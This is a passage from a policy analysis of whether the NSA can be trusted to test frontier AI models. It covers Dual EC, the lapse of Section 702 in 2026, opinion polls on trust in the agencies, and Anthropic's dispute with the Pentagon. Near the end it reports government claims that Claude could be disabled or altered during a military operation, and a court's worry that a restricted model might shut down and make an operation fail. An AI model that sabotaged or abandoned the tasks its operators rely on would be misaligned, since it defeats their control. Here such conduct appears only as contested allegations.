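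NIST later held an open competition to choose its post-quantum encryption standards. Researchers from many countries submitted designs and tried to break each other's, and NIST published the first finished standards in 2024. Some suspicion remains, and in 2022 Bernstein sued NIST for records of its dealings with the NSA on the project.

### Encryption and the Schrems rulings

Internet companies had to obey lawful orders for their users' data, but they could make it much harder to intercept that data without their knowledge. In October 2013 the Washington Post reported that the NSA and Britain's GCHQ were copying data from the links between Google's and Yahoo's data centers abroad. Both companies encrypted those links. In 2014 Apple changed its iPhone software so that the company could no longer unlock a customer's phone for the police. In 2016 WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption,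 which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message.

The leaks were not the companies' only motive for strengthening encryption, since they also had to protect customers from criminals. But the leaks had made cooperating with the government bad for business, especially abroad. In 2016 the FBI, which had not designed Dual EC or tapped Google's cables, went to court to try to make Apple help it unlock a dead gunman's phone.

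In Europe the leaks led to two rulings by the European Court of Justice. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where the NSA could obtain it through PRISM. In October 2015 the court struck down Safe Harbor, the arrangement that thousands of companies used to move personal data across the Atlantic. The European Commission negotiated a replacement, Privacy Shield, which the court struck down in July 2020. The court found that US surveillance law did not limit collection to what was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective way to challenge it in court. It also found that the American official assigned to handle their complaints was not independent enough and could not bind the intelligence agencies.

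President Biden responded in 2022 with new limits on surveillance and a special court for complaints, and the Commission approved a third arrangement in 2023. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025.

The court twice rejected US government promises that the Commission had accepted, because no sufficiently independent body could enforce them. These cases were about personal data, not AI testing, but they suggest how European regulators might treat an American assurance that a model is safe.

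### The agencies' defense

Defenders of the agencies point out that the phone program had legal approval. The surveillance court first approved it in May 2006 and renewed it about every 90 days, and Congress twice extended Section 215 while it was running. The oversight board saw no evidence of bad faith. It found that the NSA's violations of the court's rules came mostly from the scale and complexity of the system, and that the government had reported them to the court. Two of the five board members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed with its finding that the phone program was unlawful. In July 2014 the board judged the core of the Section 702 program both lawful and valuable.

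The approval was weaker than it sounds. The judges heard only from government lawyers, and no judge wrote an opinion explaining why Section 215 covered the program until August 2013, after the leak. Voters could not evaluate their representatives' votes on Section 215, because the government's interpretation of it was secret. The oversight board had no members from January 2008 until August 2012, which was most of the program's time under court supervision.

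After the leaks, the intelligence agencies began to publish more about their work. According to *Glasnost for US Intelligence* (Busby and Slick, 2018), they assumed that people who understood them better would be more likely to see them as legitimate, and that the gain in trust would outweigh the drawbacks of working more openly. Busby, a political scientist, and Slick, a former CIA officer, began polling to test the idea. They found that far more Americans thought the agencies were effective against terrorism than thought they were good at protecting privacy. One round of polling could not show whether openness was changing anyone's mind. In 2014, the oversight board had noted that almost everything the government had disclosed concerned programs that had already leaked.

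### What carries over to model testing

The privacy objection to the phone program applies only weakly to AI testing. The tester examines a company's product with the company's knowledge and doesn't need to collect Americans' messages, and under Trump's order the company can refuse. The objection would be much stronger if testers asked developers for records of what people had typed into a model. Those records could show how people misuse the model, but they would also contain the private questions of millions of Americans. A short provision in a testing law could prohibit such requests.

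Dual EC is a closer precedent, though it differs from testing in important ways. The NSA's points went into products and stayed there for years, whereas a wrong test score leaves the model itself unchanged. The NSA's motive was also clearer, since a weak standard would let it read more messages. When testing a model, it could have a motive to err in either direction. It might exaggerate the danger to keep a useful hacking tool among a few partners, or understate it to please a developer that supplies the agency.

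How NIST failed is more relevant here than the mathematics. It relied on the NSA's greater expertise, had too few people to check the advice, and accepted an assurance that the NSA had chosen the points by a classified method. CAISI would be in a similar position if it took the NSA's word for what foreign hackers can do. NIST also has less power over which models count as covered than it had over the 2006 standard, which it could have refused to publish.

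NIST's employee was right to want to avoid algorithms that could hide a back door, however honest their designer seemed. A similar safeguard is possible for a secret benchmark. Before testing a model, the NSA could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its tasks and threshold, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. A cleared outsider could later check the code against the tasks and threshold used. This would not prove that the tasks were good, but it would expose an official who moved the threshold to help or hurt a particular company.

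The phone program also shows why someone outside the agency needs to see the classified results. Officials said it stopped terrorist plots, and the public had no way to check until the oversight board read the files. VandeHei's report that the administration has turned back several unreleased models is just as hard to verify. The phone program needed a judge's approval every 90 days, but no judge reviews the NSA director's decisions about models.

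The oversight board could not fill this gap as it stands. Its mandate covers the government's efforts against terrorism, and Trump left it without a quorum when he removed three of its members in January 2025. Congress would have to widen that mandate and restore the board, or create a separate body whose members had clearances and the right to publish their findings.

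## How Section 702 lapsed in 2026

The Snowden disclosures led Congress to end the bulk collection of phone records, but it kept Section 702, the law behind PRISM. Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Its lapse in June 2026 is a good test of whether distrust causes security agencies to lose powers.

### Foreign targets and Americans' messages

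Under Title I of FISA, the government needs a court order for each target of a wiretap inside the United States. Officials must show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 removed that requirement for foreigners abroad who use American phone and internet companies. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certified to the court what kinds of intelligence they wanted and what rules the agencies would follow. If the court approved, the NSA and the FBI chose the individual targets themselves, and the companies had to hand over the targets' messages.

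The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) estimates that the program had 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 268,590 two years earlier. In 2025 the court also approved a new category of collection, on drug trafficking, alongside terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and foreign governments.

The agencies could not target Americans or anyone inside the United States. But if a target in Karachi emailed a cousin in Ohio, the agencies collected the cousin's replies too. Officials call this incidental collection. The agencies could then search the stored messages for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant, if they had a specific reason to expect the search to return foreign intelligence.

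Critics call these "backdoor searches" because the government can read an American's messages without the probable cause it would need to target that person directly. The intelligence agencies answer that they already hold the messages lawfully and that a search collects nothing new. Courts have split on whether such searches need a warrant or an exception to the warrant rule. According to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*, a federal appeals court in 2019 and a trial judge in December 2024, in the same New York case, supported the argument that they do. The surveillance court has rejected that argument.

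### Improper searches by the FBI

The FBI attracts most of the criticism because it also investigates crimes in the United States. In May 2023 the surveillance court unsealed an opinion showing that the bureau had improperly used the Section 702 database more than 278,000 times. McBrien's *Unsealed Surveillance Court Document Reveals 702 Misuse* (2023) reports that agents had searched for crime victims, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol and people arrested at protests over the killing of George Floyd. One batch of searches covered 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. The violations dated from 2020 and early 2021, and the judge called them "persistent and widespread" (Anchorage Daily News, *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others*, 2023). FBI officials blamed a misunderstanding between their employees and Justice Department lawyers, and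 said they had already fixed the problem.

The number of searches did fall sharply. The government's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* shows that the FBI used 119,383 search terms linked to Americans in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. When Congress renewed the law in 2024, it required agents to record a reason for each search and get approval first. It also banned most searches that looked only for evidence of a crime.

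In April 2026 the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had reviewed the phone records program, judged these reforms a success. Their *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) found that 98.5% of the FBI's searches for Americans complied with the rules in the first months after the 2024 law. The staff worried that agents might be avoiding proper searches for fear of punishment. But searches about politicians, journalists, religious groups and similar sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The report represents only the staff's views because the board still lacked a quorum.

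According to the Brennan Center, Justice Department overseers learned in August 2024 that FBI agents were using a "filtering" tool on Section 702 data, and that nobody was counting or tracking the searches of Americans they made with it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes the tool more mildly, as a dropdown menu that let agents narrow their results. Either way, the low official count for 2024 and the 98.5% compliance rate probably cover only the searches that the FBI logged.

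On March 17, 2026, the surveillance court issued another opinion, which is still secret, so voters had no way to check lawmakers' claims about it. Wyden (2026) wrote to fellow senators that the opinion described "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. The New York Times reported that the court had barred the agencies from using filters to examine the communications of particular people in contact with foreigners, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation (2026). Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, read the opinion in April and said that the Constitution required him to vote against renewal.

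### The Carter Page applications

Many Republicans' distrust of FISA goes back to surveillance under a different part of the act, Title I. In 2016 and 2017 the FBI obtained four Title I orders to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's first campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in December 2019 that the applications contained 17 significant errors and omissions, several of which hid facts that weakened the case against Page. An FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email that colleagues relied on for one of the renewals. The inspector general found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had led the FBI to open the investigation.

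The warrant rule that Section 702's critics want most would not have protected Page, because the FBI had already gone to a judge and given a misleading account. The case still made Republicans much more willing to vote against the intelligence agencies. In April 2024 Trump urged them to "KILL FISA", saying that officials had used it illegally against him.

### The votes from 2024 to the lapse

Two days after Trump's post, the House voted on an amendment that would have required a warrant to search Section 702 data for Americans' messages. It made exceptions for emergencies, for people who consented and for some searches about malicious software. The amendment failed on a 212 to 212 tie that split both parties, with 128 Republicans and 84 Democrats in favor. House leaders had shortened the renewal from five years to two to win over Republican holdouts, so the next deadline fell in April 2026.

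Congress missed that deadline and extended it by ten days. On April 29 the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191. According to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026), the bill increased criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to write a statement for searches involving Americans. It did not require a warrant, and the Senate declined to take it up. On April 30 both chambers agreed to a second extension, to June 12, by a voice vote in the Senate and 261 to 111 in the House (The Washington Times, 2026).

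That extension came with a declassification deal. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) describes a letter from Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asking the administration to finish its review of the March opinion in time for the debate. Wyden's letter says the administration refused to release the opinion by the May 15 deadline.

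Trump then chose Bill Pulte, the federal regulator of housing finance, as acting director of national intelligence. The choice mattered for Section 702 because the director and the attorney general sign the yearly certifications. In 2025 Pulte had asked the Justice Department to investigate several of Trump's opponents, including Senator Adam Schiff and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, for mortgage fraud. Both denied wrongdoing. His appointment was unlikely to reassure anyone worried that the administration would search intelligence databases for its enemies.

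On June 5 the Senate rejected a motion to move toward a vote on an extension, by 47 to 52. Seven Republicans joined the Democrats in opposing it, and John Fetterman was the only Democrat in favor, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). On June 11 the House defeated a short extension by 198 to 218 and left for recess. Section 702 expired at the end of the next day.

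### Warrants or Pulte?

Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, explained his June 5 vote by saying, "No warrant to protect Americans? No FISA." On this reading, the warrant dispute caused the law to lapse. The dispute had nearly produced a warrant rule in 2024, and it had reduced Congress to short extensions before Pulte became an issue for Democrats. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reports that 19 House Republicans, including Massie, opposed the June extension. The bill fell 11 votes short of a majority, so their votes could have passed it.

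The other explanation is Pulte's appointment, and Democrats' votes support it. Republicans won 220 House seats in the 2024 election, so at least 15 Democrats must have voted for the three-year renewal in April. In June only seven voted for a much shorter extension. The April bill had no warrant rule either, so the lack of one doesn't explain the drop. In the Senate, the seven Republicans alone could not have blocked the law, because even with their support the motion would have had only 54 of the 60 votes normally needed to cut off debate.

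Democratic leaders similarly told colleagues in June that they could support renewal once the Senate had confirmed a permanent director. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called it "irresponsible" to expect Americans to trust Trump, FBI Director Kash Patel and Pulte with their privacy. Republican leaders also held Democrats responsible, but disagreed about the reason. In *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026), the Senate Republican leader accused them of blocking a program they admitted was important.

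Pulte's appointment probably explains why the law lapsed in June, and the warrant dispute explains why it was already close to lapsing. Pulte served only briefly, and Jay Clayton was director by October, but Congress had still not restored the law by early December, which suggests that Pulte was not the only obstacle. Five days after the lapse, Trump said he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his election bill, and Democrats had reasons to deny him a victory before the midterms.

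Supporters of a warrant doubt that the agencies will restrain themselves under any president, and would accept Section 702 if a judge had to approve searches for Americans. Democrats who objected to Pulte doubted one appointee's restraint and independence, and said a better appointee would satisfy them. The line between the groups is not sharp, however. In *FISA*, an April floor speech, Wyden (2026) had already argued for reform by warning that "the Trump team" would use its spying powers against Americans.

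### Collection until March 2027

The lapse did not stop the NSA from collecting messages. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that under the law's transition rules, any order already in force "shall continue in effect" until it expires. The surveillance court had approved a one-year certification in March 2026, which the Brennan Center calculates will run until March 17, 2027. Until then, companies must still hand over messages and are legally protected when they do.

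Some members of Congress expect a company to challenge this arrangement in court. The government would have a good chance of winning, because in 2008 the surveillance court enforced a directive issued under an earlier law that had expired and had similar transition rules.

If Congress does nothing by March, the agencies will generally need a Title I order for each target. In 2025 the government had about 606 targets under the parts of FISA that require probable cause, compared with almost 350,000 under Section 702. The government could not get orders for many of the foreigners targeted under Section 702, because a person can have useful information without being an agent of a foreign power.

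The agencies still have a lot to lose, but the lapse has not yet shown whether their warnings were right. The oversight board's staff found that 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 contained Section 702 information from the NSA. Supporters had said that spy agencies would be flying blind without the law. Roll Call reported that Congress had lost its sense of urgency by July, partly because the collection was continuing. Derrick Van Orden, a Wisconsin Republican, said of the program, "it's not really dark".

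### The law in December 2026

Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, and privacy advocates expect the new Congress to be much more open to a warrant rule. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wants to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill before the old Congress ends. Representative Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act quickly and said that if Congress waits until next year, "it's going to be a very different 702".

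Warner is pushing for renewal, while Wyden and other privacy advocates oppose renewal without major reforms. Wyden told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform. The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director have asked Congress to restore the law. More than 25 civil society groups have asked Congress to keep the renewal out of the defense bill and to require a warrant or other court order for searches of Americans' messages.

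*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on December 4, describes the law as still lapsed. As of November 18, negotiators had not settled whether the defense bill would include it.

### Powers that need a vote

Section 702 was vulnerable because it had an expiry date. Its supporters needed majorities in both chambers, and 60 votes at key points in the Senate, even to renew it unchanged. Its opponents could block renewal without agreeing with each other, since a Republican who wanted warrants and a Democrat who objected to Pulte could both vote no.

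Congress had renewed Section 702 twice since Snowden's disclosures, so distrust alone was not enough to make it lapse. The lapse also required an expiry date, a close division in Congress and a provocative appointment. Even after the lapse, the agencies lost no collection for at least nine months.

Unlike Section 702, the NSA's role in testing frontier models does not need Congress to renew it. Trump gave the agency that role by executive order, without a vote in Congress. To end the program, the order's critics in Congress would have to pass a bill, and if the president vetoed it, they would need two thirds of both chambers to override him.

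Senators who want the surveillance to continue have also considered an executive order. On June 6, six days before the deadline, Cotton and Charles Grassley, the chairman of the Judiciary Committee, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have officials draft one, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order would be open to legal challenge because Congress made FISA the exclusive route for most electronic surveillance inside the United States. No comparable law prevents voluntary AI testing.

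An executive order cannot stop members of Congress who distrust the NSA from attaching conditions to its next budget. Compulsory testing would also need a statute, and distrust could then matter as much as it did in June.

Warner's own actions are a reason to doubt that it would. On July 15 he said his party still demanded a confirmed intelligence director before it would support Section 702. Six days later he introduced his bill to give the NSA early access to frontier models. He evidently did not think distrust of Pulte was a reason to keep the NSA out of AI testing. One likely explanation is that testing a company's model doesn't involve reading Americans' messages. Another is that a NIST board, not the NSA, would decide what counts as dangerous.

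Hawley, one of the seven Republicans who opposed the extension in the Senate, wants the Energy Department to run mandatory reviews instead. That choice is consistent with distrust of the NSA, but the Energy Department's knowledge of nuclear weapons could equally explain it.

The need for a vote also hinders people who want a civilian tester, because only a statute could create an independent authority. The NSA already has its role and will keep it if members of Congress distrust the agency but cannot agree on a replacement.

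## What opinion surveys show about trust in the agencies

Hakeem Jeffries's objection to renewing Section 702 was about the officials in charge, but pollsters have asked Americans about the agencies themselves. The answers depend heavily on the wording, because a person can think an agency is necessary and good at its job and still not trust it.

### Opinion on the NSA

The polling company YouGov has asked most directly about trust in the NSA. From February 9 to 11, 2026, it asked 1,063 adult citizens from its volunteer panel, "How trustworthy do you rate the following?", and listed 25 agencies. According to YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026), 29% rated the NSA trustworthy or very trustworthy, 29% rated it untrustworthy or very untrustworthy, and 42% chose "neither" or did not know. Fewer people rated the CIA trustworthy or very trustworthy (26%), and more rated it untrustworthy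 or very untrustworthy (37%).

YouGov asked 1,131 citizens the same question from March 24 to 27, 2025, and published the results in *Trust in Government Agencies* (2025). The table combines the two positive answers into one figure and the two negative answers into another.

| Agency | Trustworthy, March 2025 | Untrustworthy, March 2025 | Trustworthy, Feb. 2026 | Untrustworthy, Feb. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
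| NASA | 55% | 15% | 52% | 12% |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 49% | 11% | 45% | 11% |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | 48% | 31% | 37% | 31% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 43% | 25% | 32% | 26% |
| Defense Department | 41% | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| FBI | 36% | 33% | 33% | 35% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 33% | 17% | 30% | 21% |
| NSA | 30% | 27% | 29% | 29% |
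| CIA | 28% | 38% | 26% | 37% |

Each poll has a margin of error of about four points, so a change of less than about six points between polls could plausibly be chance. The NSA's numbers barely changed. The CDC and the NIH, both civilian health agencies, had the largest falls in the table, at 11 points each.

Most of that loss came from Democrats. In March 2025, 67% of them rated the NIH trustworthy, and by February 2026 only 36% did. Among Republicans, the share rose from 24% to 32%. The overhaul of the health agencies in those months under Trump's health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., is a likely cause, though YouGov did not ask people for their reasons. A scientific agency with no spying role can evidently lose the public's trust faster than the NSA does, so a civilian AI tester might not keep the trust it started with.

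Both polls took place during Trump's second term, 11 months apart, so they cannot show how the Snowden disclosures affected the NSA's reputation.

### Good at the job, less good on privacy

The polling that Busby and Slick began at the University of Texas in 2017 covers the intelligence agencies as a group. For the latest rounds, YouGov interviewed samples of 1,000 Americans in August 2023 and from July 22 to 26, 2024, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank, published both sets of results in late 2025.

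In 2024, 62% of respondents said the agencies were vital to protecting the country, according to the *2023-2024 Survey of Public Attitudes on US Intelligence* by Slick, Nguyen and Busby. Another 5% thought the country no longer needed them, and 12% described them as a threat to civil liberties. Most of the rest said they did not know enough to judge.

In the same survey, 83% of respondents rated the agencies effective at preventing terrorist attacks, 80% at discovering the plans of hostile governments, and 48% at "respecting the privacy and civil liberties of Americans". So at least 35% rated the agencies effective at preventing terrorist attacks but did not rate them effective at respecting privacy and civil liberties.

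Slick and colleagues conclude that six years of efforts by the agencies to explain themselves have not overcome public concern about privacy. Respondents in 2024 wanted more openness, and 65% thought the agencies could share more information without becoming less effective. The share was similar among Democrats (67%) and Republicans (61%).

The survey results are more favorable to the NSA as a tester of AI models than they appear, because the public's main doubt is about Americans' privacy, which testing a company's model hardly affects. But catching terrorists takes different skills from measuring what a model can do, and few respondents could have had model testing in mind. The survey had no question on whether politicians influence what the agencies report, so it measures trust in the agencies' independence only indirectly, through shifts in opinion within each party.

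### Steady decline or partisan swing

Several polls show record-low trust in the agencies, which some people interpret as a collapse. The lows may instead reflect each party's distrust of the agencies when the other holds the White House, in which case overall trust would fluctuate without declining permanently.

The Texas surveys show such a swing. In 2020, under Trump, 79% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats thought the intelligence agencies were effective at helping the president develop sound foreign policy. In 2024, under Biden, 54% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats thought so. Hardly anyone outside government can observe this work, and Slick and colleagues conclude that respondents were probably rating the president.

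The Pew Research Center found the same reversal when it surveyed 3,554 adults about various agencies from August 4 to 10, 2025. *Republicans’ Views of Justice Department, FBI Rebound* (Kiley and Cerda, 2025) reports that favorable views of the Justice Department had risen 18 points in a year among Republicans and fallen 27 points among Democrats. Because these changes largely offset each other, the share of all adults with a favorable view fell only four points, from 43% to 39%. Pew's older telephone surveys also found that people liked the Justice Department more when their own party held the presidency, but the gaps were smaller.

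The partisan split over the FBI has reversed even more sharply. *The Argument*, a political magazine, polled 1,516 registered voters from April 20 to 23, 2026, and found that 50% had a favorable opinion of the FBI and 45% of the CIA. Republicans were 34 points more favorable to the FBI than Democrats were, and 27 points more favorable to the CIA. In a 2022 Gallup poll, Democrats had rated the FBI's work 50 points higher than Republicans did. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *MAGA loves the deep state now*, thinks a change of president alone cannot explain such a shift, and points to the loyalists Trump has installed and the agents he has forced out. The 2026 poll asked about favorability and the 2022 poll about job performance, so together they show the direction of the shift clearly but not its exact size.

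Gallup's long series on the CIA is a better test of the decline. Gallup asks whether an agency is doing an excellent, good, only fair or poor job. In May 2013, the month before the first Snowden article, 40% rated the CIA's work excellent or good, according to Gallup (2024). The figure was 60% in 2019, 41% in 2021 and 40% in 2024. The CIA was rated higher six years after the disclosures than just before them, but the disclosures were mainly about the NSA, which is not on Gallup's list.

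In a Gallup poll taken from September 2 to 16, 2025, the CIA's rating fell 10 points to about 30%, the lowest since the series began in 2003. Gallup interviewed 1,000 adults by telephone, with a margin of error of four points, according to Axios' *Americans' ratings for key federal agencies plunge* (2025).

Comparing years when the same party held the White House removes much of the partisan swing. The CIA's rating hardly changed between 2013 and 2024, both years under Democratic presidents, but halved between 2019 and 2025, both under Trump. Gallup's *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen* (2025) reports that Democrats rated every agency lower in 2025 than in 2019, while Republicans rated only the Department of Homeland Security higher. If ratings changed only with the party in the White House, Republicans' ratings in 2025 should have been close to those in 2019.

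The newest Gallup results are also hard to explain as a partisan swing, because Republicans became less positive about Cabinet departments while a Republican was still in the White House. *U.S. Cabinet Department Job Ratings Worse This Year* (Jones, 2026) reports that ratings of most departments in October 2026 were lower than a year earlier, with Defense, which includes the NSA, State and Justice at new lows. *Cabinet agencies see declining Republican support, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports the Republican decline and notes that only 27% of Americans rated State and Justice positively. The same week, *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reported record lows in trust in the government's handling of both domestic and international problems.

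Pew's results differ from Gallup's. *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (Atske, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,062 adults, conducted from September 28 to October 4, 2026, in which 40% viewed the Justice Department favorably and 45% unfavorably, almost the same as in 2025. The FBI was at 48% favorable and 36% unfavorable, and Homeland Security at 43% and 42%. Pew asks for a general opinion and Gallup asks how well the department is doing its job, so people who like an institution but think it is badly run could produce both results. Trust in the federal government as a whole was 33% in spring 2025, up ten points, according to a survey by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, cited in Government Executive (2025).

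The evidence fits a large partisan swing and a real fall in ratings between Trump's first and second terms, not a steady decline since Snowden. It is unknown how much this fall affected the NSA's ratings, and YouGov's two polls show no sign that they kept falling after March 2025.

The swing is a problem for any tester that people associate with the president. The party out of power would be inclined to doubt its findings, and the parties would switch positions when the presidency changed hands between them. But legislators do not simply follow their voters. A slim majority of Republicans rated the FBI's work positively in Gallup's 2025 poll, but 19 House Republicans still voted against extending Section 702 the next June.

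### Trust in what the government tells people

A finding that a model is dangerous would reach the public as government information, and trust in government information has fallen. *State of the Facts 2026* (AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 2026) reports a survey of 1,036 adults conducted from July 29 to August 10, 2026, with a margin of error of 4.1 points. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults who trusted federal government information "a great deal" or "quite a bit" fell from 26% to 16% for health care, from 25% to 15% for jobs and unemployment, and from 21% to 12% for the environment.

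In the same survey, trust in information from federal agencies fell from 18% to 11%, the largest drop among 15 sources, according to USAFacts' *America's public data has a trust problem. Now what?* (2026). USAFacts, which publishes government statistics and co-sponsored the survey, adds that fewer people now trust federal agencies than trust YouTube and social media.

A partisan swing explains only part of this. Thomson-DeVeaux and Sanders (2026) report in *Mistrust of US government information is rising across major issues, new poll* that mistrust was higher on nearly every subject than in 2019, when Trump was also president. On education, for example, the share with little or no trust in federal information rose from 37% to 53%. They also report that answers have become more partisan, and suggest that Trump's dismantling of parts of the bureaucracy may have reduced confidence, particularly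 among Democrats.

These results should concern every federal tester, whether the NSA or CAISI, because respondents were judging the government as a whole. The results may overstate the problem, though. A report that a model can break into a bank's computers might not divide the parties the way health care, abortion and elections do. People who distrust what the government says about inflation may still install a security update when the government tells them to.

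The survey suggests that presenting data might help. Sixty percent of respondents said they were very likely to regard information as factual if it was based on data, a higher share than for any other characteristic. CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro would meet that standard, unlike a bare announcement that a model had crossed a classified threshold. People do not always act on the reasons they give to pollsters, however.

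### NIST, the NSA and AI testing

None of these surveys directly compared possible AI testers. YouGov, Gallup, Pew and the University of Texas asked about the agencies' trustworthiness or performance in general. AP-NORC asked how reliable AI is as a source of information, not who should oversee it. NIST was not among YouGov's 25 agencies, the 17 that Gallup rated in 2025 or the 12 in Pew's 2026 survey.

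Other technical agencies can stand in for NIST, but the result depends heavily on which one is chosen. In YouGov's February 2026 poll, NASA had 40 points more trust than distrust, while the NSA had none. But NASA is much better known than NIST. The Bureau of Labor Statistics is probably a closer match, since it also produces measurements that few people outside its field read. About as many people trusted the bureau (30%) as trusted the NSA (29%), but fewer distrusted it (21%, compared with 29% for the NSA). Half of the respondents chose "neither" or "don't know" for the bureau. If NIST is similar, a civilian tester would start with fewer opponents than the NSA but not many more supporters.

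Leaving the decision to developers would not solve the trust problem. In a Gallup survey from June 1 to 15, 2026, only 20% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies (Gallup, 2026). For Congress, which would have to create an independent authority, the figure was 9%. For the military it was 61%, and a general runs the NSA, so an administration might get a warmer response if it described the testers as military cyber defenders rather than as a spy agency.

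The public also has no settled view on who should watch the intelligence agencies. When the Texas researchers asked in 2024 which institution was primarily responsible for this, 28% chose the National Security Council, 22% Congress, 21% the agencies' own directors, 13% the courts and 11% the president. The president controls the council and can dismiss the directors, so about 60% chose some part of the executive branch. This is only weak evidence against having AI models tested by a body the president cannot control, because some respondents may have been describing how oversight works now rather than how they would like it to work.

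A pollster could compare the possible testers more directly with an experiment. Each respondent would read the same report that a new model was safe to release, but the tester it named would be chosen at random from the NSA, NIST, a nonprofit such as METR and the developer. Any difference in belief between the groups would then come from the tester's name.

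## Whether distrust keeps developers from cooperating

Under Executive Order 14409, developers decide whether the government sees their unreleased models, so a tester with little public support could still get every model it asks for. Of the leading developers, Anthropic had the worst relations with security officials in 2026. It fought the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and then the Commerce Department over who could have them. If distrust stops developers from cooperating, Anthropic should have refused to cooperate.

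### Two limits on military use

US intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling in one of the lawsuits that followed. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work, then signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Under Anthropic's terms, the military can use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

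In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its limits and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet run such weapons reliably and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". The surveillance argument reflects distrust of the agencies' restraint, since a promise to obey the law offers little protection where the law has gaps.

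Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that no supplier should have a veto over the military. On February 24, 2026, he told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes acting attorney general Todd Blanche making the same argument in April, that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that, as far as it knew, its two exceptions had not affected any government mission.

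Amodei refused on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI and the Pentagon announced their own deal. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered on March 5 to keep supplying the military at nominal cost until it could switch to other models. He also apologized for the tone of a leaked message he had written to his staff.

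### Two courts, two answers

The government normally reserves the supply chain label for companies from unfriendly countries, such as China's Huawei, Semafor reported. Hegseth relied on two laws, which led to two lawsuits with opposite results.

In the California case, the government's justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that the company had become hostile in the press, and that its leaders had questioned a use of Claude while operations were under way. Anthropic gave the court evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

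On August 27 Lin found that this left only "trust" as a reason to single out Anthropic, and that the government's distrust came mainly from the company's public criticism. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech, and she struck down the label under the first law, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, on September 25. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the two judges in the majority worried that an overly restricted model might shut down and cause an important operation to fail.

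The act covers anyone who might sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it, and the judges disagreed about whether this requires hostile intent. The majority read "manipulate" as simply meaning to operate or control, so it looked at what Anthropic does and not at its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, in dissent, thought Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling treats openly negotiated contract limits like sabotage.

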